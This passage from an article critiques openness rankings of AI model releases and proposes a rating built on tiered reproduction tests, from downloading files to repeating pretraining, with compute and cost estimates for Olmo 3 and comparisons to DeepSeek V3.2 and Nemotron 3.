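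Rankings also look more precise than they are. Long stretches of the August list are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that those models are tied. Two models ten places apart there may have the same score.

Fourteen models, including versions of Olmo 3, Apertus and K2-V2, share the highest score, 89, on Artificial Analysis' scale. The European index ranks K2-V2 nine places below Olmo 3. Neither result helps a team planning a reproduction decide whether Olmo 3 or K2-V2 would be easier to rebuild.

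Item-by-item notes are more useful than totals or a single rank because they show what a reader can do with a release. The European Open Source AI Index's *QwQ-32B*, on an Alibaba reasoning model from 2025, records open weights, an Apache licence, sparse training code, and no information about the data for either the base or the finished model. From these notes, a reader can quickly tell that they can run the model but not retrain it.

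### A rating based on reruns

A better rating would record how much of a release someone has managed to run. It could be a series of tests, ordered by cost, with a separate result for each. The computing estimates below are for Olmo 3 and use the formula *C* = 6*ND*. They assume that an H100 reaches 40 percent of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour.

| Test | What counts as a pass | Computing needed |
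|---|---|---|
| Download every listed file onto a clean machine | The files are complete and their hashes match | None to speak of |
| Score the released weights | The scores are within a margin set beforehand | Depends on the benchmarks |
| Run the filtering code on a sample of the raw data | The same documents survive as in the published dataset | Mostly ordinary processors |
| Continue the 32-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint for 1 billion tokens | The loss follows the published log | About 135 GPU-hours, or $270 |
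| Repeat midtraining of the 7-billion-parameter model | The scores match those reported after that stage | About 2,900 GPU-hours, or $5,900 |
| Repeat its pretraining | The loss curve and the scores match | About 174,000 GPU-hours, or $350,000 |

The first four tests are cheap enough for an index to run on a modest grant. They would also catch faults that people miss when they only read the documents, such as a dead link, a filter that no longer runs or a configuration file from the wrong stage. The fourth test needs the optimizer state and the position in the data, or must at least allow for a rough start without them.

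DeepSeek V3.2 could pass only the first two tests, because DeepSeek has not released what others would need to retrain it. Nemotron 3 could also pass tests of its filters on the data NVIDIA has released, but a continued pretraining run would lack a fifth of the mixture, so its loss could not be expected to follow the original run's. Every test is possible for Olmo 3, and Google engineers have already attempted the most expensive one by retraining the 7-billion-parameter model on TPUs.

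A fair rating of this kind would need the same safeguards as any other reproduction, which include setting a tolerance in advance and having the testers reproduce a known baseline first. The testers should also be independent of the developer, and the developer would have to publish how much results vary between seeds, at least for a small model.

An index must also record "failed" and "not tried" as separate results. Otherwise, a developer who published everything and failed one test would look no better than one who published nothing to test. Each result should include a date and the version tested, because a release can change after its launch, as K2 Horizon's did.

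Cost would still limit the last two tests to small models or wealthy testers. A developer could pay for the tests if someone else chose the testers and published the outcome, whatever it was. For the largest models, testers could use a smaller model made with the same code and data. That would show that the pipeline works, but not that the large run would succeed, because a recipe that is stable at one size can fail at a larger one, as Marin found.
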